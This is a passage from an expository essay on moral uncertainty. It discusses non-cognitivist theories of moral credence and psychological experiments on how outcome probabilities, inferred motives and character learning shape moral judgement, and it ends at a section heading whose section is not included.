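This lets Sepielli represent how certain someone is by how strongly he is for blaming an act, and how serious he thinks the wrong is by how severe that blame would be. The man who is nearly certain that tax dodging is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it mildly, and he is weakly for blaming chicken-eaters severely. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can meet Smith's challenge in the same way.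 If he is right, certitude does not create an additional problem for non-cognitivists, because they already need this structure to solve the Frege–Geach problem.

Bykvist and Olson (2012) argue in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that the being-for account has the same problems as its predecessors. Being for something is supposed to motivate, and depression saps motivation. A depressed woman may be less for praising charity work than she used to be, though she is no less sure that it is right. Whether someone is for blaming an act can also depend on things other than its wrongness. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong and yet not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks that blame does more harm than good.

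Bykvist and Olson object most strongly to the top of Sepielli's scale. In probability theory, a claim that must be true gets 1. Sepielli applies the same rule to being for something, so everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming" for theft. Anyone with the least doubt that theft is wrong is therefore more for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson compare this to someone who wants to be happy but wants freedom slightly more. On Sepielli's scale, she would have to be more for "being happy or not being happy" than for being happy, which looks absurd.

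A person's desire for "coffee or tea" should be somewhere between their desire for coffee and their desire for tea in strength. Likewise, a desire for "X or not-X" should fall between the desires for X and for not-X, but probability theory gives "X or not-X" the highest possible probability. Sepielli needs an attitude that motivates people as desires do and combines as beliefs do, and he hasn't shown that "being for" is such an attitude.

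He might borrow again from Schroeder, who suggests that even factual belief is a kind of "being for". On this view, to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 is to be for proceeding as if it were so. That would let us compare moral with factual confidence, which is hard to do if one is a desire and the other a belief. But Bykvist and Olson point out that the problems about depression and the wrong reasons would then also arise for beliefs about arithmetic.

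### Borderline cases and mixed feelings

On John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder's (2016) view, as Ridge describes it, a moral judgement combines a non-cognitive attitude with a disposition to sort acts under some descriptive concept, and moral doubt is often like doubt about a borderline case. For example, someone may condemn whatever is exploitative, and a particular job offer may meet about half of her loose criteria for exploitation. Her certitude depends on how readily she classes the offer as exploitative, so the strength of her attitude can represent importance.

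Ridge replies that hesitating over a word is different from being uncertain. If Tom has a little hair left, Sally may waver over whether to call him bald, but she doesn't think she has missed a fact about his scalp, and she won't lie awake over it the way people do over whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful. Eriksson and Francén Olinder accept that some doubts don't fit the model, because a person can endorse a standard, know exactly how it applies, and still wonder whether it is correct. They think she is mistakenly treating her judgement as a representation of the facts and then worrying that it may be false. Ridge finds this explanation too intellectual, and it does seem a serious drawback to have to say that the deepest moral doubts rest on a confusion.

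Makins thinks Smith was wrong about desires. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists measured attitudes on a single scale from dislike to like, so someone with strong feelings both ways scored in the middle, as did someone with no feelings at all. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately. A person who scores 8 for and 7 against is ambivalent, while one who scores 1 and 1 is close to indifferent. Ambivalence increases as the opposing attitudes become stronger and more evenly matched.

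Makins proposes that non-cognitivists should understand moral doubt as ambivalence. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who during the Second World War had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, whose other son was dead. Makins thinks it is more accurate to call the student torn than uncertain in the way one might be about the weather. The student knew that he wanted both, so he was not uncertain about his desires either.

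The example is well chosen, but ambivalence and doubt don't always occur together. A woman who breaks a solemn promise to drive a stranger to hospital may feel the pull of the promise all the way there and never doubt that she is doing right. Makins counts her as ambivalent to some degree, since on his definition a reason still counts when it is decisively outweighed. Conversely, someone with a faint distaste for swatting flies and no feeling on the other side isn't ambivalent, though she may be far from sure that swatting them is wrong. Makins also sets aside a person who has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival theory, because hardly anyone outside philosophy thinks like that. He may be right about how rare such people are, but they are not obviously confused.

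Pamela Robinson and Katie Steele's "multi-objective story" is a similar view, since it likens moral uncertainty to having several objectives at once. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.6 to preventing suffering and 0.4 to keeping promises, and ranks acts by the weighted total. She will make the same choices as someone who has those numbers as credences in two moral theories and maximises expected choiceworthiness. The same choices could therefore come from uncertainty between theories or from having more than one aim. But the weights sum to 1 only because we chose to scale them that way, whereas there is supposed to be a reason why credences in rival theories sum to 1.

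### The same credence as any other

Ridge now thinks that the search for a second scale was a mistake. He is a quasi-realist, meaning a non-cognitivist who hopes to justify ordinary talk of moral truth and moral belief. Philosophers commonly tie a person's credence in a factual claim to what that person would stake on it. Ridge points out that this is a fact about how the whole person would choose, rather than a part of the belief. If that is all credence is, a person can also have credence in a desire-like judgement.

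He means "stake" broadly. Anyone who crosses a road at a red light is betting that the drivers will stop. Moral bets are harder to set up, since it is unclear what it would mean to prefer $500 for certain to a ticket that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't. Ridge suggests looking at people who think that something they care about depends on the moral truth. A believer in karma, for example, might expect a lie to bring him 10 units of benefit if lying is permissible and 40 units of harm if it is wrong. He can expect a net benefit only if his credence that lying is wrong is below 0.2, so whether he lies is evidence about that credence. For people who don't believe in karma, a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, can connect choices to credences in the same way.

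This avoids most of the earlier objections. Moral and factual confidence share a scale, and a new love affair needn't change what someone would stake on the wrongness of torture. But the account has every difficulty of the betting view. For instance, offering someone a prize for banging his head on the wall changes how likely he thinks he is to do it. Ridge answers that cognitivists who rely on betting have these problems too. He also concedes that quasi-realism can't easily be combined with the view that belief consists only of credences, because existing quasi-realist theories explain what it is to *settle* a moral question.

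Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, argue that Ridge's account faces severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. Cognitivists have one clear advantage, which Ridge grants. If moral judgements are beliefs, then whatever makes factual beliefs come in degrees also makes moral judgements come in degrees. A quasi-realist, by contrast, has to check whether she can use each theory of credence.

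### Whether the degrees have to add up

The fact that some feature of a desire comes in degrees doesn't show that those degrees should obey the laws of probability. Julia Staffel, who like Sepielli builds on the attitude Schroeder proposed, has examined how far the standard arguments for those laws, which appeal to sure loss and to accuracy, apply under non-cognitivism.

The sure-loss argument carries over directly to Ridge's account. Ridge notes that accepting bets that together must lose money is a practical fault, whether or not a person's judgements represent anything. If moral judgement is instead understood as the attitude of being for something, the argument also needs the premise that the strength of this attitude determines how much a person would pay for a bet. Without that premise, someone could be quite strongly for both blaming and not blaming, and nobody could take money from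 her.

The accuracy argument is harder to apply to this view, because it depends on how far each credence is from the truth. A quasi-realist can say that moral claims are true in a minimal sense, so that "the theft was wrong" is true if and only if the theft was wrong. But Makins defines non-cognitivism as the view that moral claims are neither true nor false, so on his version degrees of moral confidence have no truth value to be close to.

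Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, replaces "being for" with planning. To judge meat-eating wrong is to plan to blame people for it, and to have credence 0.8 that it is wrong is to plan this to degree 0.8. Plans motivate, but unlike desires they ought to be consistent. You can want both to spend the afternoon at the library and to stay at home, but you can't sensibly plan to do both.

To assign degrees to plans, Beddor draws on Simon Goldstein, who treats a plan as a bundle of dispositions to do the thing, look for the means, and stop reconsidering. The degree of the plan is the proportion of relevant situations in which the person shows those dispositions, so it can't be negative. Everyone "blames or doesn't blame" in every situation, so the plan to blame or not blame has degree 1 without anyone having to yearn for it. Goldstein also argues that if two plans exclude each other,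 the proportion of situations in which a rational person plans to do one or the other is the sum of the proportions for each plan.

Additivity is the doubtful step, as it was for desires. Suppose I firmly plan to read either a novel or a newspaper on the train, and intend to choose when I sit down. In every situation I pack both and never reconsider whether to read, but I have no plan to read the novel in particular, or the newspaper in particular. My plan to read one or the other then seems stronger than the two separate plans combined. Goldstein would have to say either that I am not fully rational or that I have a half-plan for each, and neither is obviously true.

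He also has an accuracy argument for intentions. One way to build such an argument is to count a plan as accurate when the person carries it out. The arithmetic then works as it did for credences, because she will either blame the thief or not. But accuracy now depends on her own future conduct, so she could score perfectly by blaming everyone she planned to blame, whether or not they had done wrong.

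Ambivalence fares worst because it doesn't behave like a credence. Someone certain that the theft was wrong and someone certain that it wasn't both have almost no ambivalence. A person's ambivalence about a claim is the same as their ambivalence about its denial, so it doesn't supply two numbers that could add up to one, as credences should. Makins could reply that he set out to explain doubt and never claimed to provide probabilities.

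### What people should report

These theories are about what certitude is. People may misreport their own certitude, but several of the theories still give us reason to expect different answers on a questionnaire.

If certitude is a degree of being for, then people who become depressed should report less confidence in their moral views, with no matching drop in their confidence about history or arithmetic. Bykvist and Olson treat this as plainly false. They may well be right, but they offer no data, and the prediction could be tested in a clinic. Ridge's abandoned account has an odder implication, that any new passion should make people slightly less sure of all their moral judgements. The classification account suggests that confidence should be lowest for acts that meet some of a person's criteria and miss others, and that learning more facts about such an act should often fail to raise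 it.

Makins cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use in which people with more ambivalent attitudes were less likely to act on them. He takes this as a sign that ambivalence plays the role of certitude. The studies measured ambivalence and behaviour, and the link to moral confidence is his own inference.

A sharper test would give people one new reason for an act and an equally strong one against it. If the first triples the odds that the act is right and the second cuts them to a third, a Bayesian's confidence should not change. Makins expects people to find the question more important and become less confident in their answer.

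Ridge's present account offers no such test. If moral credence is the same state as any other credence, quasi-realists and cognitivists should expect people to give the same reports, including moral credences that are additive if their factual credences are. A survey that found additive moral confidence would count against the view that moral judgements combine as ordinary desires do, but it could not show that they are beliefs.

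## The view that people weigh the probabilities of outcomes

Cognitivists and non-cognitivists can agree that people have ordinary beliefs about what an act will cause. Someone who wonders whether a falling man would really stop a trolley is unsure about physics, and nobody denies that such doubt comes in degrees. Some psychologists think this kind of doubt explains much of what looks like a clash of moral principles. On their view, a person who would pull the switch but wouldn't push the man may be applying one principle, "do what is likely to save the most people", to two cases where she expects different outcomes.

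Many psychologists think people refuse to push because the thought of shoving someone alarms them. Shou and Song warn that a refusal needn't come from deontological reasoning, because a consequentialist will also refuse if she thinks pushing won't work.

### Where the numbers balance

If a bystander's only doubt is whether pushing the man will work, the expected deaths balance when she gives the push a 0.2 chance of success. Most people doubt more than one thing, though. The five might jump clear, or the man might survive the fall. Let s be the probability that the five survive if she pushes, and d the probability that the man dies. Let f be the probability that the five die if she does nothing, and r the probability that the man survives. The expected deaths are:

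- if she pushes: d + 5(1 − s)
- if she does nothing: 5f + (1 − r)

If d, f and r are all 1, the balance is at s = 0.2 as before. But if the five have a 0.3 chance of escaping by themselves, f falls to 0.7 and the balance moves to s = 0.5, so the push is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of working. A few modest doubts together can therefore turn a case for pushing into a case against it.

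### What people expect to happen

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked 112 people to each judge one of two stories. In the first, a truck driver near a cliff can hit a car with five people in it or swerve into a bystander. In the second, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent companion off a cliff. Among participants who read about the truck, 82 per cent thought killing the one was morally better, compared with 47 per cent of those who read about the hostages. Participants then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes was. The truck group thought the five were much more likely to survive than the hostage group did.

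The stories had stated only who would die, so in a second study, with 401 people, Shou and Song also stated who would *not* die, but this made little difference. Their regression results imply that participants on average gave the five a 0.74 chance of surviving if the driver swerved, but only a 0.40 chance if the participant pushed the companion. This makes sense because a gangster who forces someone to commit murder may not keep his word.

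With these averages, the formula above gives 2.1 expected deaths for swerving and 4.1 for driving on. In the hostage story it gives 3.9 for pushing and 4.0 for refusing, nearly a tie. Among participants who had only the two options, 73 per cent favoured swerving and 41 per cent favoured pushing, roughly as one would expect if people were trying to limit deaths. Once Shou and Song allowed for the four estimates, the story a participant had read no longer made a significant difference to her choice.

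They nevertheless concluded that probabilities were only part of the explanation, because almost all participants, including those who rejected killing, gave it the higher expected value. That is hard to reconcile with the near-tie in the hostage story. The formula they print for expected value also looks wrong, because it subtracts some chances of survival that it should add.

Their 2020 extension, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, is better evidence for the same conclusion. In its first study, 84 people judged eighteen dilemmas and estimated the same four probabilities for each. The dilemmas said what "will" happen, but participants rated the five certain to survive in only 14 per cent of their estimates, and the individual certain to die in 38 per cent. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues had noticed people replacing a story's assumptions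 with more believable ones, and called it "unconscious realism". The table shows five of the dilemmas, and the third column gives the result of applying the formula above to the average estimates.

| Dilemma | Chance that killing one saves the five | Lives saved on average by killing | Chose killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 84% | 2.45 | 55% |
| Crying baby | 68% | 2.26 | 62% |
| Transplant | 70% | 1.50 | 23% |
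| Footbridge | 69% | 1.42 | 24% |
| Bikers | 72% | 1.36 | 51% |

The crying baby dilemma fits the view well. Psychologists class it as a personal dilemma, like the footbridge, yet most participants chose to kill the baby. They also thought that the baby would probably die anyway, which reduces the expected loss of life from killing it. But participants were twice as willing to kill in bikers, an impersonal dilemma in which the harm happens at a distance, as in the footbridge, although the two are almost equal in expected lives. Even after the researchers allowed for all four estimates, an average participant's odds of choosing to kill were about three and a half times as high in impersonal dilemmas as in personal ones. The researchers suggest that people hold "protected values", which they refuse to trade against other goods, and that pushing a man to his death violates these values more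 than pulling a switch does.

Participants who were more averse to ethical risks gave more weight to the chance that the individual would die, and those who endorsed consequentialism more strongly gave more weight to the chance that the five would die if nobody acted.

### Changing the odds

In all these results, the same person gave both the estimate and the verdict, so it is unclear which influenced the other. An experimenter can avoid this problem by stating the probabilities. In 2015, Shou and Song gave 161 people the hostage story, the truck story, or one about a flood in which blowing up a floodwall would kill one miner and save five. When no probabilities were stated, 87 per cent favoured killing the one person in the flood story, 77 per cent in the truck story and 38 per cent in the hostage story.

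Everyone then compared the certain death of the one with an 80 per cent chance that the five would die. If a participant favoured killing, the researchers lowered the chance that the five would die. If she refused, they lowered the chance that the one would die. About four in five participants eventually changed their minds, with similar proportions in all three stories. Of the 54 who at first refused, 20 never changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 107 who at first favoured killing.

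Shou and Song took a change of mind as a sign of consequentialist reasoning. That inference is doubtful for the people who began by refusing. Someone with a firm rule against killing might agree to push a man who has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, because she would be endangering him but probably not killing him.

The people who began by favouring killing don't fit the consequentialist pattern very well either. Someone minimising expected deaths would go on favouring it until the five had only a 20 per cent chance of dying, when each option leads to one death on average. Most switched well before that, somewhere between 80 and 50 per cent, so they responded to the odds without minimising expected deaths. At 50 per cent, they were accepting 2.5 expected deaths to avoid one certain death. Shou and Song suggest that people may prefer a gamble to a sure loss, or may count killing as bad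 in itself.

The second study in the 2020 extension was meant to remove all doubt about the outcomes. In eight dilemmas, 138 people read that the outcomes "will" happen, and another 134 read that they had a "100% chance" of happening. Participants who read "100%" were more willing to kill in every dilemma for which *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* gives figures. Support for killing was 82 per cent in this group, compared with 78 per cent in the "will" group, in the switch case, and 43 per cent compared with 36 per cent in the footbridge case.

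Doubt about outcomes therefore affects verdicts. But making the outcomes certain shrank the gap between the two trolley cases only from 43 percentage points to 39, which suggests that doubt isn't the main reason people treat them differently. The researchers point out that some participants may have doubted the "100%" too. That seems likely, since someone who doesn't believe a man's body can stop a trolley won't necessarily believe it because a questionnaire says it's certain. The researchers didn't ask these participants for their own estimates, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

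Brand and Oaksford, in *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, changed the odds less openly. They gave 225 people four versions of each of five dilemmas, with a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". In one dilemma, a hospital attendant could divert poisonous fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. Three versions said that after ten minutes there was a 50 per cent chance that a lethal dose had already reached the five. Each then said that five, ten or fifteen minutes had passed, and participants had to work out the chance of a rescue. The fourth version left out the odds.

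On average, people found the act more permissible when the odds were better, both in the footbridge case and in cases where people usually give consequentialist answers. But ratings of the transplant case, in which a doctor kills a healthy person to give his organs to five patients, hardly changed, perhaps because most people already rated it close to "forbidden". Ratings of the switch case didn't change at all. Brand and Oaksford had varied the odds in that case by changing the length of an old, frayed signal wire, and they suspected that participants didn't believe the length would matter.

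In a second experiment, the researchers told 70 people the chance of success outright, and the switch ratings moved too. They argue that the participants in the first experiment can't merely have been trying to please, or those participants would have responded to the wire. This is a reasonable defence of the first experiment but a weaker one of the second, because someone who rates the same story four times, and sees that only a percentage has changed, can easily guess what the experimenter wants to know. The transplant result is ambiguous too, because a rule that forbids the act whatever the odds would also keep ratings near the bottom of the scale.

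### Lives multiplied by chances

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, scanned people's brains while they considered hypothetical life-and-death choices that varied in the number of lives at stake and the probability of the outcomes. According to *Post-conventional moral reasoning is associated with increased ventral striatal activity at rest*, the main result was that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with the expected number of lives lost or saved. These regions also respond to the value of ordinary goods such as food and money. Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that our capacity for such decisions seems to depend on brain structures that first evolved for more basic choices, such as how to get calories.

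If he is right, the brain doesn't need a special moral faculty to take both lives and probabilities into account. But *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* raises a good objection. The number of deaths multiplied by their probability is the same for everyone who reads the story, so it cannot explain why one reader decides to act and another doesn't. Two people might both recognise that a push would save 1.4 lives on average and still disagree about whether to push.

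### Knowing how things turned out

Learning the result of an action also changes how likely people think that result was. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer used this effect to change people's probability estimates without giving them any probabilities. In one of the study's six dilemmas, a government can prevent famine by growing genetically modified corn, which might cause allergies and destroy the food chain of some animals. The researchers randomly assigned 671 people to judge one dilemma before the result was known, after learning that the harm had occurred, or after learning that it had not.

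Of the participants who didn't know the result, 31 per cent judged the action impermissible, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew the harm had occurred and 19 per cent of those who knew it hadn't. Their estimates of the probability of harm followed the same pattern, at 46, 61 and 29 per cent, although the researchers had told participants to answer as if they didn't know the result.

Afterwards, participants picked their main reason from a list. Hindsight changed the estimates similarly in everyone, but it shifted the verdicts only among the 274 who said they had weighed costs against benefits, not among the other 397. This suggests that people differ in whether they use outcome probabilities at all, and that an average over everyone may describe neither group. The evidence would be stronger if participants had named their reasons before giving a verdict. The correlation between estimate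 and verdict also varied a great deal by topic. It was −0.66 for the corn but only −0.19 for threatening a kidnapper with torture to find a missing boy.

Fleischhut and colleagues acknowledge that learning of the harm could also have changed the verdicts in other ways. People may judge a decision by its result alone, or assume that a government ought to have foreseen what happened. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* examined these possibilities in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her budget on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. When the river then floods and kills three people, participants think she had less reason to believe that no flood would come, so they find her more negligent and blame her more. Their judgements of how much punishment she deserves depend more directly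 on the deaths.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to undo the effect of the result on blame. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result, or to imagine other results, helped somewhat. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been worked best. Fixing the probability weakened the effect, which is good evidence that perceived probability is part of the cause.

Probabilities don't explain every effect of outcomes on moral judgement, though. Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Moral judgments of risky choices*, asked participants about a decision-maker who could save 400 of 600 people for certain or take a two-thirds chance of saving all 600. Both options save 400 people on average. Participants still tended to give him credit for a good result after a typical choice, and to judge him more harshly for a bad result after an unusual one. Which choice was typical depended on whether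 the story described the options as lives saved or lives lost.

### Does the forecast drive the verdict, or the verdict the forecast?

People may also decide that an act is wrong and then persuade themselves that it wouldn't have worked. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This held for artificial dilemmas and for real ones such as capital punishment. In another study, essays that argued only about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself changed readers' beliefs about its drawbacks and benefits. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto) calls this process "factualization", meaning that people construct factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluations.

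A person could say both that waterboarding is wrong and that national security will suffer without it. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, Liu and Ditto think such stances are rare because giving up something useful on principle is uncomfortable, and believing that torture doesn't work is easier. If they are right, some of the doubt people express about whether pushing the man off the footbridge would work comes from their disapproval of pushing, so it can't explain that disapproval.

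Shou and Song tested for this in 2017. Some participants gave their estimates before their verdicts and others afterwards, and the order made no significant difference. Comparing the two orders is a weak test, since participants can decide whether to push while still reading the story. A third group had an extra option in which nobody died, and around nine in ten took it. They had no need to defend a decision to kill or to refuse, but they estimated the original outcomes much as everyone else did. The 2020 extension repeated this check with four dilemmas and added a version in which the extra option was terrible. Again the estimates didn't differ significantly.

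The extra option rules out the kind of rationalisation in which people adjust the facts to defend a choice they have just made, but not the kind that Liu and Ditto describe. A participant who chooses to negotiate with the gangster may still think that pushing her companion would be futile because she finds the idea repugnant.

Experiments show that probability estimates and moral judgements influence each other. Moral ratings shifted when Brand and Oaksford changed the odds, and factual beliefs shifted when Liu and Ditto changed only the moral argument. A correlation between estimates and verdicts will therefore overstate how much the estimates explain, but nobody in these studies measured by how much. Researchers could test this by asking a separate group how likely a heavy man is to stop a trolley if he slips off the bridge. The physics is the same as when he is pushed, but nobody has done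 anything wrong. If this group gave a higher figure than people who read about a push, the difference would show how much disapproval affects the forecast.

### Certain about morality, unsure about trolleys

Someone whose moral verdicts depend on the odds may still have no moral doubt. Suppose Ana is certain that the right act is always the one with the fewest expected deaths. She will push if she thinks the chance of success is 0.3, and refuse if she thinks it is 0.1. Ben has a credence of only 0.5 that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but he thinks the risk of doing something so wrong is never worth taking, so he refuses whatever the odds. An experimenter who varied the odds would find that Ana's verdicts change and Ben's do not, even though Ben is the one who is morally uncertain.

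A non-cognitivist can therefore accept every result in these experiments. If moral judgements are like desires, they should depend on what people expect to happen, just as someone who wants a coffee is less keen to walk to a café that is probably closed. The results don't show whether the judgement that pushing is wrong comes in degrees, or whether those degrees add together as probabilities do.

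Doubt about outcomes can also make moral confidence look additive when the person has no moral doubt. Suppose someone is certain that pushing is right if it saves the five and wrong if it doesn't. If she thinks it has a 0.7 chance of saving them, she will be 0.7 confident that pushing is right and 0.3 confident that it is wrong. These add up to 1 because the probabilities she gives to the two outcomes add up to 1. A psychologist who wants to learn whether moral doubt has the structure of probability therefore has to ask about cases in which participants have no doubt about the facts. The experiments on "will" suggest that telling participants the facts is not enough to remove that doubt.

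## The view that people judge others by inferring what lies behind the act

The shopper who saw the theft is at least as likely to wonder why the man did it as what it will lead to. Some psychologists think that people judge one another largely by inferring a person's likely motive, circumstances or character from what he did, and praising or blaming him accordingly.

Bayes' rule is a natural model of how people infer what lies behind an act. Because the causes they infer are facts about the person who acted, the view doesn't require anyone to have credences in moral claims.

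### Would I have done the same?

*How Likely Is it that I Would Act the Same Way* proposes a particular use for these inferences. According to the paper, an observer judges someone's behaviour mainly by how likely it is that she would do the same in his shoes. When she sees a theft, she considers the contexts in which she too would steal, and estimates how likely it is that one of them is the real one. The paper turns this idea into a Bayesian model. The equation and numbers below are a simple illustration of the idea rather than the paper's own:

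approval = P(c₁ | E) × P(I would do it | c₁) + P(c₂ | E) × P(I would do it | c₂) + …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible contexts, and E is everything the observer knows about the case. The shopper began with probabilities of 0.2 for need, 0.5 for resale and 0.3 for the thrill. Suppose she thinks she would steal with probability 0.8 if her own child were hungry, and never for resale or the thrill. Her approval is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. When she recalls that the man walked past the whisky, her probability that he was in need rises to 0.5, and her approval rises to 0.40.

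That 0.40 is her forecast of her own behaviour, made without knowing which situation she would be in, and not her credence that the theft was permissible. The two can be very close, though. Remembering the whisky also raised her credence that the man did not do wrong, from 0.18 to 0.375. A psychologist who had only her verdicts on this theft could hardly tell whether she was asking "would I do that?" or "was that wrong?".

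In four studies with 601 participants, using fictional stories or economic games, the "act the same way" model predicted people's judgements better than theories that emphasise social norms or perceived harm and utility. The theft suggests why those theories might predict less well. A theory that includes only the broken rule and the shop's loss can't explain why the formula matters, because both are the same whatever the man's motive. However, a norm against stealing can have an exception for hungry children, and a harm theory can include the benefit of the food. An observer using either would also need to know how likely the man was to be in need. The best rival to the model is therefore a norm or harm theory that also averages over possible motives. Outperforming a theory that ignores motives shows that motives matter, but it doesn't show that people judge others by considering how they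 would probably act themselves.

People seem able to imagine the contexts that the model needs. *Imaginative Thought* describes research in which participants tried to imagine circumstances that would make an immoral act acceptable. In a case involving a Muslim passenger, some supposed that the passenger had been rude, so that the act had nothing to do with religion. Others supposed that he had been threatening people, so that the act protected them. Participants rarely answered that such an act could never be acceptable, and rarely imagined a world with very different norms. They mostly changed the facts rather than the moral norms, as the model would predict. However, the researchers had asked them to look for excuses. In *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision*, 122 people judged how others had shared something, and they took longer when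 they knew that information about whether the recipient deserved it would follow. This suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to missing context even when nobody has asked them for an excuse.

In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review evidence that the weight people give to what was in someone's mind differs between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment, between kin and strangers, and between cultures. It also changes under time pressure. They propose that people look into mental states when the benefits justify the effort. If so, the shopper might give a neighbour's motives much more thought than a stranger's.

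### One motive or several

In the equation, the shopper's approval is an average over every motive she considers possible, which is hard to work out. An easier method is to pick the most likely motive and treat it as certain. Her approval would then be 0 at first, when she settles on resale, and would jump to 0.8 when she remembers the whisky and settles on need. With averaging, the same evidence raises her approval from 0.16 to 0.40.

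Outside morality, people often simplify by treating the likeliest possibility as certain. If they think a bird is 65 per cent likely to be a heron and 35 per cent likely to be a crane, they may predict its behaviour as if it were definitely a heron. Johnson, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Predictions from Uncertain Moral Character*, tested whether people do the same with motives. They wrote eight stories in which someone does something that looks bad but probably has an innocent explanation. In one, Cindy drives the wrong way down a one-way street and hits a teenage cyclist. She says she didn't know it was one-way, but a police officer wonders whether she wanted to teach the boy a lesson for getting in her way earlier.

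One group of participants estimated how likely each motive was. On average they gave the innocent one 75.1 per cent and the bad one 24.2 per cent. A second group learned the motive for certain and estimated how likely the person was to do some other bad thing, such as driving with an expired registration. Their average was 26.4 per cent if the motive was innocent and 65.6 per cent if it was bad. Someone who combined the motives correctly should therefore answer

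0.751 × 26.4 + 0.242 × 65.6 ≈ 35.7 per cent.

A third group, who read the uncertain version, gave an average of 31.9 per cent. This was significantly above 26.4, so the bad motive had some influence on their predictions. It was slightly below 35.7, but not by a statistically significant amount by the usual standard.

But the average doesn't show that any individual combined the motives. In about 19 per cent of responses, participants thought the bad motive was likelier. If everyone had considered only the motive they thought likelier, the average would have been about 0.81 × 26.4 + 0.19 × 65.6 = 33.8 per cent, which is closer to the actual average than 35.7 is. Johnson and colleagues recognised the general problem and looked separately at the participants who thought the innocent motive was likelier. These participants' predictions were above the level for a definitely innocent person in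 six of the eight stories, significantly in three. In one story they were significantly below it. Some people probably do keep a suspicion in mind while thinking it unlikely, but this is fairly modest evidence that people generally do.

Johnson and colleagues also tested explanations that had nothing to do with morality, such as forgetting to turn the headlights on, and found no sign that participants gave these any weight unless they were the most likely. This is weak evidence that people reason more carefully about bad motives than about forgetfulness, because even learning for certain that someone had a trait like forgetfulness raised the relevant predictions only from 49.8 to 60.7 per cent, so there was a much smaller effect to find. The participants were also asked to predict what Cindy would do next, not to judge how much she was to blame. Someone might hedge their predictions about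 Cindy but still blame her as if the most likely motive were certain.

### Learning what someone is like

A single theft says little about the thief's character, but people usually see more of one another than that. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, studied how an impression builds up. Their participants watched two "agents" choose between more money with more painful electric shocks for a stranger, and less money with fewer shocks. The researchers generated the choices from a formula in which the value of the more harmful option is

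V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

The number κ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the agent dislikes harming others. An agent accepts the harmful option when V is above zero, that is, when the money per shock exceeds κ / (1 − κ). The "bad" agent had a κ of 0.3 and would give a shock for anything over 43p. The "good" agent had a κ of 0.7 and required more than about £2.33 by this formula, though the published figure is £2.40. Participants predicted 50 choices by each agent and learned after each one whether they were right. After every third choice they rated the agent from "nasty" to "nice" and said how uncertain they were.

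In the researchers' model, a participant has an estimate of the agent's κ and some uncertainty about it. Each choice that she fails to predict changes her estimate. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the rule in a simple form, which amounts to

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × surprise,

up to a scaling factor. If a choice produces a surprise of 0.6, it moves an estimate with an uncertainty of 0.5 by 0.30, and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 by only 0.06. An older learning model, named after Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, multiplies every surprise by the same fixed rate. The Bayesian model fitted the predictions better, which suggests that people do learn faster when they are less sure.

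*The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* also supports this view, using a different method. Participants thought better of the character of someone who mimicked them or shared their tastes, but information about the person's moral conduct reduced or removed this bias. Moral information changed impressions based on liking more than liking changed impressions based on moral information. The researchers attributed this difference to how certain people were of each kind of impression.

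In Siegel and colleagues' first study, 38 participants rated their uncertainty at 28.6 out of 100 for the bad agent and 20.6 for the good one. The model also had to let impressions of the bad agent change more readily. The researchers had matched the two agents' choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well from both, so the evidence itself can't explain the difference. They repeated the result in larger online samples, but found no such difference when participants learned about good and poor basketball players.

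One possible explanation is that people expect others to behave well, so bad behaviour surprises them. To check this, the researchers asked a separate group to guess how most people would choose. The average guess was a κ of 0.445, not significantly different from the midpoint of 0.5. This group had only 30 people, but participants who expected the agents to be nicer also didn't show a larger difference. The researchers instead suggest that a threatening person makes us more alert and less settled in our opinions, which would also make it easier to forgive someone who turns out better than he seemed.

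To test that idea, the researchers had 364 people learn about an agent whose behaviour then improved or got worse. When it improved, people revised their ratings more for the bad agent than for the good one. This fits forgiveness, but the rating scale may have contributed, because the good agent had much less room to rise. In the earlier studies, the good agent ended at around 80 out of 100 and the bad one at around 42. Participants also reacted almost twice as strongly when behaviour got worse as when it improved. The model doesn't predict this on its own, and the researchers suggested that people see a good person who turns bad as a threat. They add that their agents did only mild harm, and that people may learn differently about someone who commits assault or murder.

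### What a good fit establishes

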